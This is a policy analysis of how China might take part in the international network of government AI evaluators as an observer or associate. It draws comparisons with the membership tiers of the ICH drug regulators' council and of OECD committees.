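# Observer and Associate Status for China in International AI Evaluator Networks

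## The evaluator network and China's place outside it

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of government bodies that test advanced AI models and compare their testing methods. Its ten members are the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Kenya and the European Union. Most take part through an AI safety institute, a publicly funded technical body that examines what AI models can do and what harm they could cause. AI evaluators also include private firms and non-profit groups. The Network started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025.

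China has AI developers close to the frontier but does not belong to the Network. Many international regulatory bodies let non-members take part in a limited way. An observer can usually attend some or all meetings but cannot vote. An associate has more rights, often close to a member's within one project or committee. Whether either status could work for Chinese evaluators depends first on what the Network is, how it makes decisions, and how much access Chinese participants have already had.

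### From Bletchley to a network of ten

The membership list goes back to one session of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met company leaders to discuss testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists eleven governments, and China is not one of them. The eleven are today's members except Kenya, plus Germany and Italy.

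The same eleven signed the Network's founding text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), at the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. They acknowledged the Bletchley session in its first paragraph. The statement commits them to very little. They state a "shared ambition" to develop a network "among key partners", without defining "key partners". The steps they list "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations "where appropriate". They also mention promoting suitable research security practices, the closest the statement comes to a condition on who may take part.

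The list then changed without any visible procedure. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, records that the US Secretaries of Commerce and State announced in September 2024 that Kenya would be in the first group. Kenya had never signed the Seoul Statement. Germany and Italy were no longer separate participants, and the EU delegation represented them instead.

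The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as inaugural chair. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, reports in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International ...* (2024) that the ten "initial members" had agreed on a mission statement beforehand. In it they described the Network as a forum for technical expertise "from around the world" and named four areas of work: research, best practices for testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and global inclusion and information sharing.

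A year later the members met in San Diego, alongside a large machine learning conference, and replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation". Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) describes the role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. The network most recently met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another machine learning conference, and still had the same ten members.

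### What the Network produces

The Network produces guidance, statements of agreement and some shared technical work. In San Francisco, the members presented a research agenda on synthetic content (AI-generated images, audio and text that people may take for real), backed by more than $11 million pledged by governments and foundations. They also agreed that risk assessments should meet six criteria, including transparency and reproducibility. Finally, they reported on a first joint testing exercise, in which several members ran the same tests on the same model and compared results.

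Since the name change, the network's work has narrowed to evaluation methods. In February 2026, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set out eight points on which the members agreed and five on which they did not. Most of the agreed points are good scientific practice, such as stating a test's purpose before running it, documenting methods so that others can repeat them, reporting uncertainty, and checking performance in several languages. The members did not agree on which information evaluators should share and which they should withhold, and that question matters more for any outsider's access.

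The first full guidance document followed in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. It explains, in order, how to decide what the test is for, define the ability to be measured, choose existing benchmarks, design the protocol, and write, run and debug the code. When comparing models, evaluators should use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but they need not use the same prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one. Finding a better prompt is part of elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do.

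The members' document does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, or how to build new tests. Much of what a government would want to keep from a rival falls in those areas. The members may not avoid them for long, since the next round of best practices will give particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For the same round, the Canadian institute contributed a paper that argues for maximum transparency about methods but for withholding chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber test data and the details of successful attacks on safeguards.

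None of these texts is binding. The July document advises third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for governments and businesses, and the members describe it as a complement to existing guidance, chiefly a draft from NIST. The Australian government also presents it as help for evaluators in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The Network is not a standard-setting body, as Adan, Guest and Araujo observed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Others could still use its guidance in rules they write. CSIS suggested in 2024 that the EU's AI Office, which had to draw up codes of practice for developers of the largest models, might use the Network's work if it judged that work mature enough.

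A vote in the Network carries no legal weight, and the finished documents are public, so anyone in Beijing can download the July guidance. Outsiders miss the stage before publication, with its drafts, unpublished results, arguments over method and working contacts among technical staff.

### No published rule on admission, votes or observers

Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues found that the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making decisions, and no secretariat of its own. The British and American institutes organised the meetings with help from other agencies of their governments. Adan and colleagues thought it better to regard the Network as a gathering of separate entities than as an entity itself. *Safer together*, an article from the same period in which The Future Society, another policy group, summarised its own report, presents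 admission and terms of reference as tasks for a secretariat that did not yet exist. The article urges the members to settle criteria and terms of membership at San Francisco.

The subject was on the members' agenda, and NIST's fact sheet says they would discuss "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" there. If they reached a written agreement, it has not appeared in the Network's main public statements since. The December 2025 announcement gives the new name and the coordinator's role, while the February 2026 statement, the July 2026 guidance and the British account of the Seoul meeting cover evaluation practice. Each lists the ten members, but none describes how an eleventh could join, how members vote or what an observer is. The ten governments meet at least once a year and have appointed a coordinator, so they probably have some internal understanding of who may attend. Unpublished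 terms of reference may exist, but there is no public rule for an applicant to satisfy.

Members seem to decide substantive matters by consensus, since the February statement separates agreed points from unagreed ones. Kenya joined without signing the founding text, so signing was not a requirement. Having an institute was not required either. Elmgren and Guest noted in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (November 2024) that neither Kenya nor Australia had set one up when they were invited to San Francisco. Australia has since acquired one, which contributed to the 2026 guidance. Admission in 2024 appears to have been by invitation, and the host appears to have had the most influence.

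Outsiders already attend the network's meetings without formal status. According to NIST, AI companies, academics, civil society groups and "scientists from non-Network governments" joined the San Francisco sessions. Industry and technical organisations attended in San Diego, and industry and civil society attended in Seoul in 2026. Admitting a Chinese observer would therefore formalise and extend what members already do case by case.

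The Network's lack of a rulebook both helps and hurts China. No clause bars China, and the Network could create an observer's seat without amending a treaty. But China has no procedure for applying and expecting a reasoned answer, and because the Network runs on consensus, one determined member could probably stop the idea early. The most likely objector is the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI, the renamed American institute) takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". British announcements from the same period refer to trust and adoption. Both governments signed up to the same technical programme, but the American aim is hard to reconcile with a Chinese seat of any kind.

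### Chinese attendance so far

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led China's delegation of academics to the Bletchley summit. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that one speaker went further, calling for every country to have something like an AI safety institute and for a network to connect them. The magazine gives his name only as "Yi", almost certainly Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

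The record of the second day is less clear. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants, and Wu did not appear in the official photograph. Yet China's science ministry said the next day that he had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday, as Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). A longer copy of the report, *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023), includes a remark by Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, that for some sessions among like-minded countries "it might not be appropriate for China to join". It also says that China did not back that day's agreement on model testing and that the ministry would not explain why. The public record therefore does not settle whether Britain kept China out of the testing agreement or China declined to join. It does show that Britain was willing to admit a Chinese official to some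 sessions, exclude him from others, and not publicly mention his presence in at least one that his ministry says he attended.

Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, where the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments. The Chinese government did not sign the statement that announced the Network. Six months later, China was not invited as a state to the San Francisco meeting. The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had said in September that officials were still working out "who might come in terms of scientists". *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford project that follows Chinese technology policy, reports that experts from Chinese institutions doing comparable work joined some of the meetings without formal membership. The published accounts of the San Diego meeting and the 2026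 Seoul meeting do not mention Chinese participants, but this does not prove that none attended.

The reasons China stayed outside the network are disputed. One explanation is that it had no national institute to send. DigiChina thought this was at least part of the reason, but conceded that the back story was unclear. Elmgren and Guest described a circular problem. Founding an institute on a Western model to join a Western-led club would be humiliating if the club then refused China, so doubt about being admitted weakened the case for founding one. They also pointed to rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai over who would run the institute.

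China's lack of an AI safety institute cannot explain much of its absence from the network, since Kenya and Australia joined without one. It explains even less since February 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions presented itself as the country's counterpart to those institutes, under the name China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Seventeen months later, the network's membership was unchanged. The members' reluctance to admit China is therefore a stronger explanation, perhaps together with China's unwillingness to ask.

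### The IAPS proposal

Adan and colleagues propose the most developed plan for bringing China partway into the network. It has three tiers, like those of bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

| Tier | Who would qualify | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an AI safety institute or an equivalent national body | Vote on the Network's decisions; lead working groups; use all shared resources | Take part in all activities; help run the Network, for example by hosting meetings; keep strong cybersecurity |
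| Associate member | Countries with some government work on AI safety, still at an early stage | Join working groups; use selected resources; follow some decisions without a vote | Contribute actively to working groups; share information relevant to the common resources |
| Observer member | Other countries, international organisations, academic institutions and companies with relevant expertise | Join specific working groups or projects; use selected resources | Give expert input; support public engagement |

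A working group is a small set of experts with a particular job, such as drafting a text or building a test. Some groups would be permanent, and others would last for a single project. The paper favours the temporary groups for trying out newcomers, including Chinese research institutions, because a collaboration that goes badly would end with the project and the members would have learned something about whom to invite next time. A small secretariat would serve the whole structure, with permanent places for the countries whose institutes are most developed (in 2024, probably Britain and the United States) and rotating places for other core members.

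The paper offers two options for China. Under the first, the Chinese state becomes an associate member. The associate tier is mainly for beginners, but Adan and colleagues also intend it for countries that have serious programmes and that core members hesitate to work with closely because of weak cybersecurity or geopolitical concerns. Core members could then cooperate with Beijing where interests overlap without having to engage it on subjects such as human rights. The paper cites Bletchley as a precedent, since Chinese officials were invited to some of its meetings but not others.

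The second option, for members who do not want the Chinese government to take part, is to admit particular Chinese institutions or people as observers. These could be well-known scientists and policy scholars, university centres, or technical organisations such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The paper notes that one of its candidates, a think tank inside the industry ministry, has closer links to the state than the others, which makes the two options less distinct than they seem.

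Adan and colleagues advise against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, because companies would probably object and some members have weaker security than others. They suggest that methods for testing national security risks might stay among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. China, as an associate, would therefore be excluded from some work along with several full members, so its position would be less humiliating than it might first appear.

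One weakness of the plan is that it gives votes only to the top tier, though the Network has no known voting procedure. Its criteria, read strictly, would have placed Kenya below the core, and Australia too in 2024, so adopting them might have meant demoting governments that already sat as equals. The paper also warns that once tiers are written down, some participants will think their own too low. A government that hesitated to found an institute for fear of a snub might well object to a second-tier seat. The paper also describes its lowest tier inconsistently, as open to "other countries" in the summary table and to "actors other than countries" in the text.

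### Status as a bundle of rights

The IAPS paper uses its labels oddly, since an observer ordinarily attends meetings without taking part in the work. Its observers may join working groups, but the paper does not provide for them to watch the members deliberate, as associates can. The rights attached to "observer" and "associate" differ between organisations, so the terms are unclear unless those rights are listed.

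It is more exact to treat any status as a bundle of separate rights, each of which a body can grant, limit or refuse independently. Five cover nearly everything at issue for Chinese evaluators:

1. The right to attend: a place in the room, for a whole meeting or for named sessions.
2. The right to speak: to join the discussion, submit papers and suggest items for the agenda.
3. The right to read: to receive material the body does not publish, such as agendas, drafts, minutes and test results.
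4. The right to join working groups: to help draft a text or carry out a project, including a joint testing exercise.
5. The right to decide: to vote or, where a body works by consensus, to withhold agreement.

Recent events show that a participant can have some of these rights without the others. According to his ministry, Wu Zhaohui attended a meeting on the second day at Bletchley, but his government had no part in the agreement reached that day. Companies sent people to talk with the members at San Diego, but the published consensus was the members' alone. Under the IAPS plan, a core member would hold all five rights. An associate would have the fourth right, part of the third and a seat at some of the deliberations, but not the fifth. An observer would have the fourth right for chosen projects and part of the third, and could speak as an expert within those projects.

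The rights also differ in how easily a body can revoke them. A chair can exclude a guest from the next session, but nobody can take back a document the guest has read or a testing technique the guest has helped apply. Security objections therefore apply mainly to the third and fourth rights, and least to attending a session whose contents the members are willing to publish.

Each right usually comes with a duty. The Seoul signatories based their cooperation on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity", and the IAPS plan requires associates to share relevant information of their own. If a Chinese evaluator received draft methods or test results, members would ask for something comparable in return, and the exchange would need approval in Beijing as well as in the members' capitals.

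## Observers at the drug regulators' council (ICH)

The International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) has written rules on three points the Network leaves open: who may apply, what an observer may do, and how an observer becomes a member. In the ICH, drug regulators and industry associations agree on common technical guidelines for developing, testing and making medicines. A company that follows them can send largely the same data to regulators in several countries without repeating trials for each. Regulators and research-based drug companies from the United States, the European Union and Japan started the ICH in 1990 as an informal conference.

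The ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) describes the five steps that each guideline goes through. A working group of experts drafts a technical document, and its topic leads sign it. All the members then try to agree on the document, and the regulators among them adopt it as a draft and open it to public consultation. Regulators collect comments in their own countries, and the working group revises the text. The regulators adopt the final version, and each puts it into force at home. Anyone can read a guideline before it is final, but the earlier debate takes place among the working group's experts and the members of the Assembly, the ICH's general meeting.

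### How the 2015 reform opened the council

Chinese experts could help draft ICH guidelines years before their regulator could apply for a seat in the governing body. In 1999 the ICH set up a Global Cooperation Group for regulators and regional bodies from outside the founding regions, which China's drug regulator later joined. From 2004 the regional bodies could observe working groups. In 2011 the ICH accepted experts from outside regulators into the groups for the first time. They came from China, Chinese Taipei, South Korea and Singapore, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet in *ICH allows first non-ICH regulators into QSE working groups; guidelines progress announced*.

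On 23 October 2015 the ICH became an association under Swiss law, governed by an Assembly. In its announcement, which the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy reproduced as *ICH announces organisational changes as it marks 25 years of successful harmonisation* (2015), the ICH invited regulators from around the world to join those of Europe, Japan, the United States, Canada and Switzerland as members. Lindström-Gommers, the European Commission official who chaired the Assembly, explained in the slides *ICH Reform* (2016) that the ICH changed its legal form because the old informal arrangement would have been difficult to continue with more participants.

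The ICH also offered everyone in the Global Cooperation Group automatic observer status. The ICH had 8 members and 2 observers in 2015, and 13 members and 22 observers a year later. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), a notice from the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic. When the Assembly met again in November 2026, it promoted Hong Kong from observer to member. WAM, the Emirati news agency, reported that Oman had become an observer. If the Assembly admitted nobody else, the ICH now has 26 members and 43 observers.

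### What an observer may do

Lindström-Gommers set out the rights attached to each status as they stood in October 2016. The ICH usually amends its procedures twice a year, so details may have changed since.

| Status | Assembly meetings | Experts in working groups | Vote | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observer | May attend | No automatic right to appoint them | None | None |
| Standing Observer | May attend | May appoint them | None | None |
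| Industry member | May attend | May appoint them where a guideline will affect the member | Yes, but not on adopting guidelines | Support compliance with guidelines |
| Regulatory member | May attend | May appoint them | Yes | Implement guidelines |

The ICH has only two Standing Observers, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA). Both sat as observers on the steering committee before the reform and kept their privileges. According to IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*, these privileges let the federation attend both the Assembly and the smaller Management Committee without a vote, and send two delegates, plus one expert and one alternate to each working group.

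Ordinary observer status is easy to get. An ICH representative called the criteria "quite basic" in May 2016, according to *ICH looks to global expansion*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Observers pay for their own attendance, and the ICH expects them to come regularly, though it can do little if they don't. Regional groups, such as those of APEC and ASEAN, can also hold observer seats. The Assembly can invite others as ad hoc observers for a single occasion.

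The ICH has applied its rule on experts more loosely than its wording suggests. In May 2021, according to its anniversary publication, 759 experts sat in 34 working groups. The 31 ordinary observers had sent 64 of them, about two each, and the two Standing Observers had sent 31, about fifteen each. The eight founding and standing members had 441, or 55 each. An ordinary observer therefore has no right to a place in a working group but can often get one when the ICH wants its expertise.

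Of the five rights listed earlier, only attendance is secure for an ordinary observer at the ICH. It cannot vote, and it needs permission to join working groups. The right to read matters less than it would elsewhere, because since 2013 the ICH has published the agendas and reports of its governing meetings and the work plans of its active groups on its website.

### From observer to member to the Management Committee

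A regulator that wants to become a member must meet three conditions, which Lindström-Gommers listed in 2016:

1. It has regularly attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two consecutive years.
2. It has appointed experts to a certain number of working groups.
3. It has already implemented three guidelines when it applies: Q1 on stability testing (how long a drug keeps its quality), Q7 on manufacturing active ingredients, and E6 on the conduct of clinical trials.

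The Assembly then decides, by consensus if it can. It normally meets twice a year, so an applicant can miss only about one meeting in two years. The second condition gives existing members some control over who qualifies. Applicants must already have appointed experts to working groups, but ordinary observers have no right to appoint them, so an observer that the ICH kept out of these groups would have trouble qualifying.

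Some regulators have moved quickly from observer to member. *ICH updates on upcoming guidelines, adds new participants* (Mezher, 2020) reported that Turkey's regulator became an observer in 2018 and a member in 2020. Hong Kong's took three years, from 31 October 2023 to 17 November 2026. Its government had expected the process to take eight to ten years, according to *HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026), an official news report.

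The Management Committee ranks above ordinary membership. It handles finances, oversees the working groups and recommends which topics the ICH should take up. The founding and standing members have permanent seats. The Assembly elects up to four other regulators and two industry associations for three years, by secret ballot and simple majority. According to *Report on Virtual ICH Inchon Meeting* (Zhou, 2021), slides by a senior official of the Chinese regulator's drug evaluation centre, a regulator seeking election must have taken part regularly in all ICH meetings for four years and have had experts active in at least two working groups.

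A candidate must also show that it applies the guidelines, which the ICH sorts into three tiers. Tier 1 contains the three guidelines required for membership. Tier 2 contains five more, on reporting side effects, medical terminology and the common format for drug applications. Most of the rest are in Tier 3. In 2018 a candidate had to have fully implemented one Tier 2 guideline and documented that it had implemented at least twelve from Tier 3. By 2021 the requirement had risen to three from Tier 2 and half of Tier 3, with the remaining Tier 2 guidelines due by 2023.

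To check whether authorities have implemented its guidelines, the ICH commissions surveys from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a British-based subsidiary of the data company Clarivate. CIRS asks each authority which guidelines it has implemented, then asks drug companies whether they agree. The ICH Management Committee uses the results to judge candidates' eligibility, and RAPS noted of the 2021 survey that observers can also use them to see whether they are ready to apply. The 2024 round covered 64 guidelines, 19 authorities and 26 international companies, according to Citeline's industry news report *ICH Guidelines*.

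Company reports are a real but limited check. Companies bear the cost when a country departs from a guideline, so they have a reason to report it, but they also need that country's authority to approve their drugs. In the 2019 survey, covered by RAPS, the authorities said they had mostly implemented guidelines unchanged. Observers had modified them most often, ordinary regulatory members less often, and the founding and standing regulators least.

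### How China got in

China's regulator, then the China Food and Drug Administration and now the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), skipped the usual first step of becoming an observer. As a participant in the Global Cooperation Group, it could have become one automatically in 2015. But the observers Lindström-Gommers listed in October 2016 included the regulators of Australia, Chinese Taipei, India, Mexico, Russia, Singapore and South Korea, but not China's. According to RAPS, China's regulator was also not among the new observers that the Assembly admitted the next month. The Assembly approved it as a full member in June 2017.

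No published account explains which meetings China counted towards the attendance rule. The rule for regulators concerns attendance and does not mention observer status, so Chinese officials could have come as ad hoc observers, or perhaps in the delegation of a regional group such as APEC's. The Assembly elected China's regulator to the Management Committee in June 2018, only a year after admitting it. If the committee's four-year attendance rule already applied then, the ICH must have counted meetings that Chinese officials attended before their regulator had any formal status in the reformed body.

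The expert condition is easier to explain, since Chinese experts had been eligible for working groups since 2011. The evidence on whether China had already implemented the three required guidelines, Q1, Q7 and E6, is mixed. Pink Sheet's *Innovation The Big Winner As China Joins ICH* traces Chinese rules based on ICH texts back to 2010, when the regulator issued guidelines on the common application format. But it also reports that many people in the industry expected membership to bring Chinese rules closer to the three guidelines. The ICH may have accepted Chinese rules that were close to these guidelines on paper and left the rest for later.

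Joining the ICH required political approval as well as meeting the technical conditions. The regulator made membership a priority for 2017, and in May its commissioner, Bi Jingquan, met Theresa Mullin, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official and a deputy chair in the ICH. When the regulator announced that it was joining, it added that China's foreign ministry still had to give formal clearance.

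China then did much of what it had promised. The ICH had 57 finished guidelines when China joined. For each one, the NMPA draws up a timetable, produces an official Chinese translation and announces the date from which the guideline applies. It had put 46 into effect by April 2021, according to NMPA (2021), and reported training nearly 16,000 people in 2020. The regulator says it had adopted and implemented all 69 guidelines by June 2024, in an account reproduced by EFSPI (2024), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry. NIAID's *China Profile Updated* records that China has since adopted the revised E6 guideline on clinical trials, effective 31 March 2026.

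The claim of 69 out of 69 should be discounted somewhat. On Q12, the guideline covering changes to a drug's manufacture after approval, *A Global Industry Survey on Post-Approval Change Management and Use of Reliance* found that China had only begun a pilot in August 2023, though the ICH's website listed it as having implemented the guideline. China still compares well with other members, since only the United States and Japan were also listed as having implemented Q12 in June 2024. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*, a review of rules for treatments that use living cells or altered genes, also found Chinese guidance less aligned with American and European standards on several technical points, including how long companies must follow patients. Zhou conceded in 2021 that judging whether an authority adheres to a guideline is "very complex" and has to be done case by case.

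China's influence grew along with its compliance. The Assembly re-elected China's regulator to the Management Committee in 2021 and 2024, though in 2021 only three regulators stood for up to four places. By October 2025 China was taking part in 45 ICH working groups, according to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*, a professional magazine. China had once received ICH standards from outside, but it was now helping to write most of the new ones.

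### Chinese Taipei and Hong Kong, China

Unlike China's regulator, the Taiwan Food and Drug Administration (TFDA) was an observer before it became a member. It gained observer status on 3 February 2016 and membership on 7 June 2018, at the Kobe Assembly that also elected China's regulator to the Management Committee. In its June 2018 press release, the ICH called the new member "TFDA, Chinese Taipei", using the name under which Taiwan takes part in many international bodies. Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the name Taiwan throughout its own announcement, *Taiwan becomes member of International Council for Harmonisation*, and thanked "like-minded nations such as the United States" for their help.

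The form of ICH membership made it easier to admit the TFDA. Members are regulatory authorities and industry associations, and a country's name only shows where an authority works, so the ICH could admit the TFDA without ruling on Taiwan's status as a state. The ICH had also used "Chinese Taipei" for Taiwan's experts since 2011, well before China joined, so the Assembly had no new name to negotiate in 2018. China had been a member for a year by then, and the public record does not show whether it objected. ICMRA, a coalition of medicines regulators, also lists the TFDA as an associate member under "Chinese Taipei".

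Hong Kong's regulator joined in November 2026 as "Hong Kong, China", represented by its Pharmacy and Poisons Board. The Hong Kong government credited Beijing's support. Three regulators with separate drug rules now sit in the Assembly under names that Beijing accepts, and each has its own vote. An AI body with a Taiwanese participant would also face the question of what to call that participant, but membership in AI bodies is more often taken as a sign of political alignment.

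### Why drug guidelines are an easier case

Admitting China early carried little risk for the ICH because participants learn little that is not later made public. The revised Q1 guideline on stability testing is typical. The ICH issued the draft in April 2025 and the final text on 26 November 2026 (RAPS, *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, 2026). An official in the working group saw the text before everyone else and could change it, which is valuable to a country with a large drug industry. If that official had passed every draft to a domestic company, the company would have gained a head start on a rule its competitors were about to receive.

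Most of the confidential material in drug regulation is held outside the ICH. ICH guidelines set out which studies companies should run and how to present them. Companies submit the results to each national regulator with their applications for approval, and the ICH does not need those results to write its next guideline. Competing companies also take part in the ICH through their associations, so members already draft on the assumption that rivals are listening. The ICH has some secrets, and Zhou mentions recent amendments on maintaining confidentiality, but a leak would not stop its work.

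A guideline also becomes more useful as more people know and apply it, whereas a test for dangerous AI capabilities can become less useful, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model on them. The Network's published guidance, like an ICH guideline, benefits from being widely known, but its unpublished test material does not. The ICH precedent is therefore most relevant to attending meetings and drafting methods for publication.

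Both sides also gained commercially from China's entry, which may explain why the FDA and the foreign companies welcomed it. Foreign companies wanted to stop running separate trials for the Chinese market, where sponsors had often waited three to five years for permission to start one. Chinese companies wanted foreign regulators to accept their data. In return, China had to implement ICH guidelines, and CIRS could check whether it had. The Network's guidance is not binding, so its members would need other evidence that a Chinese evaluator was applying agreed methods, such as published evaluations that others can repeat.

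The arrangement has also lasted through a bad period in relations between Washington and Beijing. China's regulator won its third term on the Management Committee in June 2024 and met bilaterally with the FDA in January 2025. The FDA has a permanent seat on the same committee, and its officials have continued to settle technical questions there with their Chinese counterparts, on a subject where neither government has much to hide from the other.

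## Invitees, Participants and Associates in OECD committees

An ordinary observer at the ICH is guaranteed only the right to attend, and the members decide the rest case by case. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, has much more detailed written rules on the rights of non-members. Government officials meet in its committees on tax, trade, digital policy and other subjects to compare policies, collect statistics and draft standards. Each committee can admit a non-member as an Invitee, Participant or Associate. A country can have a different status in each committee, and China holds all three across different committees.

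### What each status gives

The *Revised Resolution of the Council on Partnerships in OECD Bodies* (OECD, 2022) sets out the current rules for non-members that take part in OECD committees and the working parties under them. It does not cover the Council itself, the OECD's governing body, in which every member government has a seat. These non-members are called Partners, and each is an Invitee, a Participant or an Associate. The fees in the table are for 2026.

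| | Invitee | Participant | Associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The committee, from a list the Council has approved | The committee, under a plan the Council has approved | The committee, under a plan the Council has approved, always after discussion in the Council's External Relations Committee |
| For how long | One meeting at a time | Open-ended, with a review every two years | Open-ended |
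| Annual fee | None | €14,100 for a committee, or €4,800 for a single working party | €67,400 or €26,700 for a committee, as the committee chooses |
| Open meetings and items | Meetings named in the invitation, sometimes only certain items; no confidential items | All meetings, except confidential items | All meetings, except on the admission of new OECD members and a few other matters |
| Right to speak | If the chair allows it | Yes, and may propose agenda items | Yes, as a member |
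| Part in decisions | None | None | Yes, and may join the bureau, the group of officers that steers the committee |
| Do conclusions bind it? | No | Only if it expressly agrees | Yes, unless it states otherwise |

The step from Participant to Associate is much larger than from Invitee to Participant. A Participant can regularly attend meetings and has some influence over the agenda, but must supply information the committee asks for. According to the OECD's summary of the rules, an Associate has the same rights and obligations within the committee as an OECD member. The Council can let a committee call its Associates "members". To qualify, a country must show that it shares the committee's goals and standards, both through its policies and by adhering to the legal instruments the committee selects, which are mostly formal recommendations to governments.

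Either side can end Participant or Associate status with twelve months' notice. A committee can stop inviting an Invitee without notice. The rules discourage committees from keeping a country as a guest indefinitely. A committee that has regularly invited a country for four years or more without proposing it as a Participant must give its reasons.

### Confidential items and documents

A committee's chair can close an item to Invitees and Participants by marking the discussion as confidential. The Chair of the Council can also bar them from a particular discussion. They are always excluded from talks about a country joining the OECD, and from talks about a country adhering to a legal instrument that they have not adhered to themselves.

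The Council's resolution does not list grounds for marking an item confidential or require a vote or an explanation. The Partner misses the item and returns for the next one, which makes the procedure easy to use and fairly easy to accept. The Network could adopt it to keep an observer out of discussions of unpublished AI tests.

The chair's power does not extend to Associates. They do not take part in discussions of accession or of instruments they have not adhered to, or in any other activity that their invitation excludes. A committee that wants to exclude an Associate from a subject must therefore decide this before the Associate joins. This is a serious drawback of the higher status for a body that works on AI testing, where the sensitive topics change from year to year.

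The resolution has no separate clause on documents. The closest guide is the arrangement for countries negotiating to join the OECD, which may attend all but confidential sessions and have "access to related documents" but take no part in decisions. Participants and Invitees probably receive papers on a similar basis, for the items open to them, so a chair who closes an item to them would also withhold its documents. Associates take part in the full range of a committee's work, so they should see most of what members see, subject to the OECD's rules on classified documents.

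### How a committee chooses its partners

Each committee writes a strategy for working with non-members, then draws up a Participation Plan that names every Partner, its status and the conditions attached. The Council approves the plan by mutual agreement, so a single member can hold it up. Nearly forty committees and programmes have such plans, including the steering committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an OECD body.

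Older OECD guidelines named two tests for admitting a non-member to regular sessions. The country had to be a "major player" in the committee's field, and its presence had to bring "mutual benefit". Committees had to analyse both, with figures where possible, and to recommend such invitations "sparingly". The Council has since replaced the two tests with one question, whether a partnership would serve a "mutual interest". Committees weigh three things in answering it:

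- how the Partner's economic development affects that of the members;
- what institutional and policy know-how the Partner has;
- how many Partners the committee can take in and still work efficiently.

Committees still consider what a partner contributes and whether both sides benefit, but they no longer have to prove each separately. The Council also wanted more partners to participate at a higher level. According to a 2013 OECD paper, the newer rules made Associate status feasible in most OECD bodies.

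China would easily pass these tests in almost any committee that deals with AI, since its companies build advanced models and its policies affect other countries' policies. The rules do not cover whether a Partner is a rival or a security risk, but members can still act on such concerns. When a country applies on its own initiative, the OECD's secretariat notifies the members, and if any member objects within fifteen days, even without giving a reason, the application counts as rejected.

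The conditions for Associates are much more demanding. Under the OECD's *Participation Plan* for its Digital Policy Committee, for example, a candidate needs developed digital policies, adequate means of enforcing them and the ability to supply data for the committee's main databases. It must also have attended regularly as a Participant for "a significant period of time" and adhere to thirteen legal instruments, on subjects including privacy, broadband and AI. When the OECD last amended the plan, in May 2023, the committee had no Associates.

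### China's standing

China has been one of the OECD's five Key Partners since 2007, alongside Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, according to the OECD's account of its relations with Beijing. The OECD's *Members and partners* still lists it as one. Key Partner status does not itself give a country a seat, but the OECD expects every committee to work with the Key Partners, and a committee can invite them as Invitees or Participants without asking the Council first. Associate status still needs the Council's approval.

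China's status varies considerably by OECD committee. It is highest in the Committee on Fiscal Affairs, according to that committee's *Participation Plan*, last amended in September 2025. The *Participation Plan* for the Trade Committee, amended in November 2025, gives China the lowest status, as does the plan for the industry and innovation committee.

| Body or project | China's status | Since |
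|---|---|---|
| Committee on Fiscal Affairs | Participant | 2004 |
| Project on base erosion and profit shifting | Associate | 2013 |
| Working party on exchange of tax information | Associate | 2014 |
| Forum on Tax Administration | Associate | 2024 |
| Trade Committee and its working parties | Invitee | 2013 |
| Committee for industry and innovation | Invitee | 2013 |
| Digital Policy Committee and its working parties | Invitee | 2006 |
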